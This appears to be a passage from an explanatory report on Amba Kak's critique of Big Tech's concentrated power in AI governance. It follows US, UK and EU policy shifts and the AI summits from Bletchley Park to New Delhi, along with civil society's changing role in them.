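In *Make no mistake, AI is owned by Big Tech*, Kak, Myers West and Whittaker warned that Microsoft, Amazon and other large companies would use their position to set the policy agenda for AI. Kak had also told TIME that regulation on the industry's terms would entrench it. Her proposals therefore depend heavily on who writes the law, and she offered no method for limiting the influence of the companies' lobbyists.

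Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised a more basic objection, telling Scientific American that companies' readiness to accept risk-based rules had "set off red flags". She argued that governments should start with people's rights instead. Kak's proposals fall between the two approaches, because she wanted both tests for risk and compliance with laws that protect people now.

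### What has happened since 2023

The American momentum mostly ended under Donald Trump. He revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025)). A further order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register (2025)). In August 2025 Trump also revoked Biden's wider 2021 order on competition (White House's *Executive Order 14337* (2025)).

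The FTC's role in AI has changed as well. Biden had encouraged it to consider new rules for the AI market. In December 2025 Trump asked it to help remove some state AI laws, directing its chairman to explain when federal law overrides them. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) describes these as laws that would require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

Procurement fared better, because OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) replaced the Biden guidance but kept much of its purpose. Agencies must still avoid costly dependence on a single supplier, and their contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. The memorandum does not cover the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

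In Britain, the CMA followed up its report in April 2024 with more specific warnings, including that powerful companies could restrict access to key inputs and use partnerships to extend their market power, according to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*. The CMA was also investigating the cloud market but had not yet decided where to use the new powers that Parliament was considering.

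Although the voluntary approach to testing was called "fragile", it outlasted a change of government. On the day Kak spoke, Labour, then in opposition, promised binding tests before release, according to UKTN (2023). Labour took office in July 2024, but the institute's tests were still voluntary when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The change reflected a greater emphasis on crime and national security, and gave the institute no power to block a release.

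The United States returned to voluntary testing in June 2026, when a new order from Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation objected in *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* that developers who help design the framework also help choose who else may join. Kak's question about whether evaluators are independent applies equally to this arrangement.

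The European Union has come closest to what Kak asked for. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers provide the legal access and enforceable consequences that the Bletchley statement lacked. Kak's rule on release would still go further by requiring every developer to prove its case before a wide launch, while the Commission can choose when to intervene.

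### Rules for the business model

By August 2026 Kak was also asking for more than penalties. She spoke to the American news programme Democracy Now! after Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle accusations that it had deliberately designed addictive products it knew were harmful to children. The accusations came from prosecutors in 47 states, Washington, D.C. and US territories. Meta also agreed to change its designs for underage users.

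In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Kak called the settlement "the least they can do". She argued that governments could not rely on fines or lawsuits "after harms have already transpired", and called for "rules that go to the root cause of the business model". She had criticised the surveillance business model at Bletchley Park, and a rule aimed at it might limit the personal data a company can collect, or the features it can use to keep children online, without waiting for anyone to prove an injury in court.

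## How has Kak judged the summits that followed?

Kak ended her Bletchley Park speech by looking ahead to the next two summits, in South Korea and France. She hoped that by then the leaders would be "in a very different room", one that was broader, more representative of the people AI affects, and "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

Kak has since welcomed parts of the later summits' agendas, but she has not credited any summit with contesting the companies' power. A host government can include a wider range of people by changing the guest list, but contesting that power is much harder because it depends on the summit's purpose. Even a summit with thousands of guests could leave the companies' power unchallenged.

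### Seoul: a smaller room

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) guidance lists 50 participants, and AI Now is not among them. Nine of the 50 (18 per cent) come under academia and civil society, compared with 38 per cent at Bletchley Park. Industry's share rose slightly, from 33 to 36 per cent.

Four of the nine are universities or research institutes, two work on extreme risks, and one is the Carnegie Endowment. Only the Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI systems, do work much like AI Now's. The list again has no trade union. AI Now may have declined an invitation, but either way the range of groups represented had not broadened.

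The main result of the 2024 Seoul summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed. They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

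These commitments were more specific than anything the companies had accepted at Bletchley Park and gave outsiders something definite to check. But each company would set its own threshold and decide whether a model had crossed it, and no law required them to keep these commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the text as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted.

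There was already some evidence that companies might not keep voluntary promises. In late April, Politico had reported that three of the four major developers that agreed at Bletchley Park to open their models for testing had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access before release. Computer Weekly, which cites that report in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Six months earlier, Kak had called the companies' consensus on testing fragile, and the lack of access was an early sign that she was right.

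### Paris: support for the aim, doubts about the race

Kak and Sarah Myers West attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 as delegates. The AI Now Institute published their joint statement on 10 February, during the summit.

Kak and Myers West began with some sympathy for the hosts. They wrote that the summit was meant to interrupt years of AI boosterism and promote a public interest vision, in which people build and govern AI to serve public needs and not mainly company profit. They said they "strongly support" the French government's efforts to build an open and decentralised system of this kind.

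They also expected the effort to fail unless governments gave equal attention to a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". This follows from Kak's argument about scale. If a publicly funded model has to run on the dominant companies' chips, part of the money will go to the firms the model was supposed to compete with.

Kak and Myers West objected mainly to the language of an AI race, the idea that a country must build AI before its rivals do. They called this urgency false and argued that it narrowed governments' choices to whatever strengthened the leading companies, and drew attention away from what people use AI for, including surveillance and replacing workers. They added that governments and companies were setting the terms of the race in private, outside the summit. If so, inviting a wider range of people to Paris could not have changed those terms much.

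The statement also has sections on three subjects that Kak had barely raised in 2023:

- **Labour.** Most proposals at the summit concerned retraining workers whose jobs AI would change. Kak and Myers West wanted "co-determination", under which workers and their representatives would have a decisive say in how employers use AI, or whether they use it at all, and a share of any gains in productivity.
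- **Climate.** They objected that delegates mostly treated AI as a tool for sustainability, when AI was itself putting strain on the climate. They wanted governments to keep the building of AI infrastructure within what the planet can sustain.
- **Military use.** The prominence of military AI on the agenda was, in their view, another sign of race thinking. They warned that it spread unreliable tools into dangerous settings and enriched defence contractors.

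The labour demand is the most concrete, because co-determination already exists in countries such as Germany, where employees elect members of company boards. The climate demand includes no number or method. Neither demand would have been easy for dozens of governments to settle in two days.

The Paris summit had a broader agenda than Seoul's, which brought it closer to what Kak had asked for, and AI Now had two delegates there. France, India, China and many other countries signed a declaration that listed avoiding market concentration among its priorities, though Britain and the United States did not sign. The declaration did not oblige any government to open a competition case. Kak and Myers West wrote that a ground-up agenda would "germinate best outside the confines of the Summit".

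### New Delhi: a forecast made in January 2026

In January 2026, a month before India hosted the fourth summit, Kak wrote about the series again in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay with Sumedha Deshmukh, Astha Kapoor and Mila Samdub. They described how the original vision had become diluted as the theme moved from safety to action and then to impact.

All four authors share responsibility for the paper's judgements, which are the fullest Kak has put her name to on the summit series as a whole. They granted that governments had produced a consensus on risk at Bletchley Park and that companies had made high-level promises at Seoul. But they argued that giving voluntary schemes this legitimacy "can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. They repeated Kak's 2023 complaint that the formal agreements neglected present harms, and added children's online safety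 to the list.

Deshmukh and colleagues also complained that hosts had "consistently" kept the second day for closed conversations between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society. Kak had experienced this arrangement firsthand. By this account, the change she asked for in 2023 had not reached the talks where it mattered most.

### The doubts about India's "third way"

India presented itself as an alternative to the United States and China, a country that would use technology for the public's benefit and speak for the Global South. Deshmukh and colleagues liked the idea but doubted that India's plans lived up to it.

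Much of their doubt came from India's experience with digital public infrastructure, the government's name for shared systems such as Aadhaar (digital identity) and UPI (payments). Promoters presented these as open systems that would free the country from large technology companies. Yet two American-owned apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, now dominate UPI payments. In the essay, they also blamed automated welfare systems for excluding people from benefits, with little accountability for the officials or companies responsible.

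The payments example does not fully support their argument, since the two apps run on a network operated by an Indian organisation. But AI could turn out worse because the positions are reversed, with foreign companies owning the leading models and most of the computing power, and Indian start-ups building products on top. Deshmukh and colleagues asked whether such start-ups would ever be more than "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies".

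They saw the same pattern in recent deals. OpenAI was expanding access for teachers, Anthropic was promoting its models in farming and education, and Google was using India to test and refine its models. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had announced cloud and training projects. In the essay, they argued that India would gain users and services from these arrangements but not control.

The phrase "Global South" also troubled them, because it suggests a single group with common interests. Rwanda and Nigeria were competing with India for investment by offering themselves as places to scale up AI products, and India was exporting its own software platforms to poorer countries. Deshmukh and colleagues argued that governments were in effect advertising their populations to AI companies as customers and sources of data. The same countries also supplied little-seen labour, minerals, land and water.

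They offered a useful test of the summit's promise to "democratise" AI by asking whether a government would challenge the concentration of computing power and data or settle for "access", meaning more computing power and a chatbot for everyone. On languages, they asked whether India would support local alternatives or just help the dominant chatbots reach more speakers.

Finally, they thought India was leaving governance to others. Its official AI guidelines advised regulators against "compliance-heavy regimes" and favoured "techno-legal" methods, in which engineers build rules into software. That leaves companies largely to police themselves, as they did under the Seoul commitments.

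### Should campaigners attend at all?

The four asked, "Should we even engage?", and they had good reasons to stay away. Campaigners were winning more at national level and in local disputes over data centres than at international meetings. The summits were opaque, consultation was often a formality, and the agenda changed with the wishes of particular governments and companies.

They nevertheless chose to take part because they thought critics could use a summit even without controlling it. Bletchley Park's focus on existential risk had provoked a debate about existing harms, and the French summit's theme of public interest AI had let campaigners raise the issue of competition. New Delhi might let them raise Global South concerns and help local and national campaigns link up. Deshmukh and colleagues described this as a narrow opportunity on an uneven playing field. Their case is modest and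 rests on influence over debate rather than decisions. It would be stronger if they could point to a government that changed its policy as a result.

The essay opened *Reframing Impact*, a series that AI Now produced with the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, and The Maybe, which makes a podcast on technology and politics. AI Now lists pieces on twelve terms commonly used around the summit. Meredith Whittaker covered open source, Audrey Tang democratisation, Timnit Gebru "frugal AI", Abeba Birhane "AI for good" and Naomi Klein climate. Joan Kinyua, who represents data labellers in Kenya, covered "human capital".

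A host of Computer Says Maybe, The Maybe's podcast, said these were good words that "get co-opted and kind of become meaningless". The producers conducted long interviews, posted them in full on YouTube and edited them into three episodes. The contributors give their own views, and Kak is credited only on the opening essay. The series included some of the affected people, such as Kinyua, whom Kak had found missing at Bletchley Park, but it could not make the delegates listen to them.

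### What Kak supported at the United Nations

Kak was more hopeful about another forum. On 25 September 2025 she addressed a meeting at the UN General Assembly that launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular discussion among countries. She framed her remarks as three points "in support" of the UN's goals (AI Now Institute, 2025).

She backed an independent scientific panel because companies had spent enormous sums with no clear path to profit, giving them a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefits of AI and play down the risks. "We can't rely on companies grading their own homework," she said. She wanted reliable evidence above all where mistakes are most serious, such as in hospitals and on the battlefield.

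Kak also supported wider access to the resources that AI needs, but she wanted governments to go well beyond that. She proposed that they fund alternative kinds of AI development that answer to communities, redistribute the gains through taxation, and act together to stop the dominant firms from shutting others out. These economic measures are broader than those she cited in 2023, which concerned competition rules and government purchasing.

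Kak welcomed an inclusive dialogue but warned about sovereignty. She said a national AI strategy could easily become "patronage for domestic business actors", and she wanted it to serve people's urgent social and economic needs instead. The same concern appears four months later in the essay on India.

Part of the difference in tone comes from the occasion, because Kak was speaking at the dialogue's launch and could only judge its aims. The first full meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That is far more countries than any AI summit has drawn, but the summits attract technology chief executives, who ignore other international forums, as Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledged.

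### Did more people mean more influence?

New Delhi was by far the largest summit. Vinod Rai, a former auditor general of India, reported delegations from over 80 countries, about 20 heads of state and some 300,000 participants (Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*). That was roughly 2,000 times the attendance at Bletchley Park, which drew about 150 people a little over two years earlier.

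A figure like that counts all visitors, whether or not they met a minister or saw a draft agreement. A closed session in New Delhi could still have been as narrow as the one where Kak spoke.

The official language was inclusive. In the Indian Prime Minister's Office's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Narendra Modi said that AI must be "democratized" and must not reduce people to data points or raw material. He also wanted to "keep the command in our own hands", and compared AI to a satellite navigation system that suggests a route while the driver decides. The comparison is about people's control over machines and leaves open who owns the navigation system, the question Deshmukh and colleagues had expected the summit to avoid. Their forecast looks sound on this point. But Kak does not appear to have published an assessment of the New Delhi summit since it took place,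 and the January essay should not be treated as one.

Academics also had complaints. The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, an opinion article, argues that researchers have lost ground to "billionaire founders and corporate evangelists" and should put risk, ethics and governance back at the top of the agenda. It treats the principles of Bletchley Park as the standard to return to. Kak shares its concern about the companies' influence but thought the problem had begun by Bletchley, telling TIME in 2023 that industry had already captured the conversation there.

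The summits also have achievements. Their regular dates give governments and companies a deadline, and the companies' chief executives attend. This format produced the Seoul commitments and the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, in which experts from many countries review the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The report is close to what Kak asked for at the UN, which was evidence that does not come from the companies. Her criticism of the summits gives the report too little credit.

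Civil society has probably had some influence on what the summits discuss. Present harms, public interest AI and market concentration all received more attention after 2023, though governments had their own reasons for raising them. There is much less evidence that civil society has influenced what companies must do, since none of the four summits produced a binding rule.

### From the summit to the assembly

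Kak's central argument has hardly changed: she still objects to concentration of power and to voluntary promises. In an October 2026 interview on the Agents of Tech programme, she discussed monopolies and the public cost of supporting AI companies. But her view of where to press the argument has changed a good deal. In 2023 she asked leaders to redesign their own meeting. By 2025 she expected the best ideas to come from outside such meetings, and in August 2026 she told Democracy Now! that the era of looking to technology chief executives for answers to social and political questions was "gone".

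AI Now then held its own event, the People's AI Assembly, in New York on 19 October 2026 with More Perfect Union, a news organisation that covers working people (AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union's *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*). The speakers included the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, along with Klein and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026)). Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable and backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres, according to coverage collected on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page.

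The assembly was clearly meant to challenge the companies' power. It could not commit a company or a national government to anything, but a mayor has some say over what gets built in a city. This fits the view in the January essay that local fights are the most effective.

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Kak does not appear to have commented on it. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the event, and plans preparatory consultations that civil society can join (BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). The summit's two stated priorities are the opportunities of AI and its trustworthy use, with no mention of competition or concentration of power.
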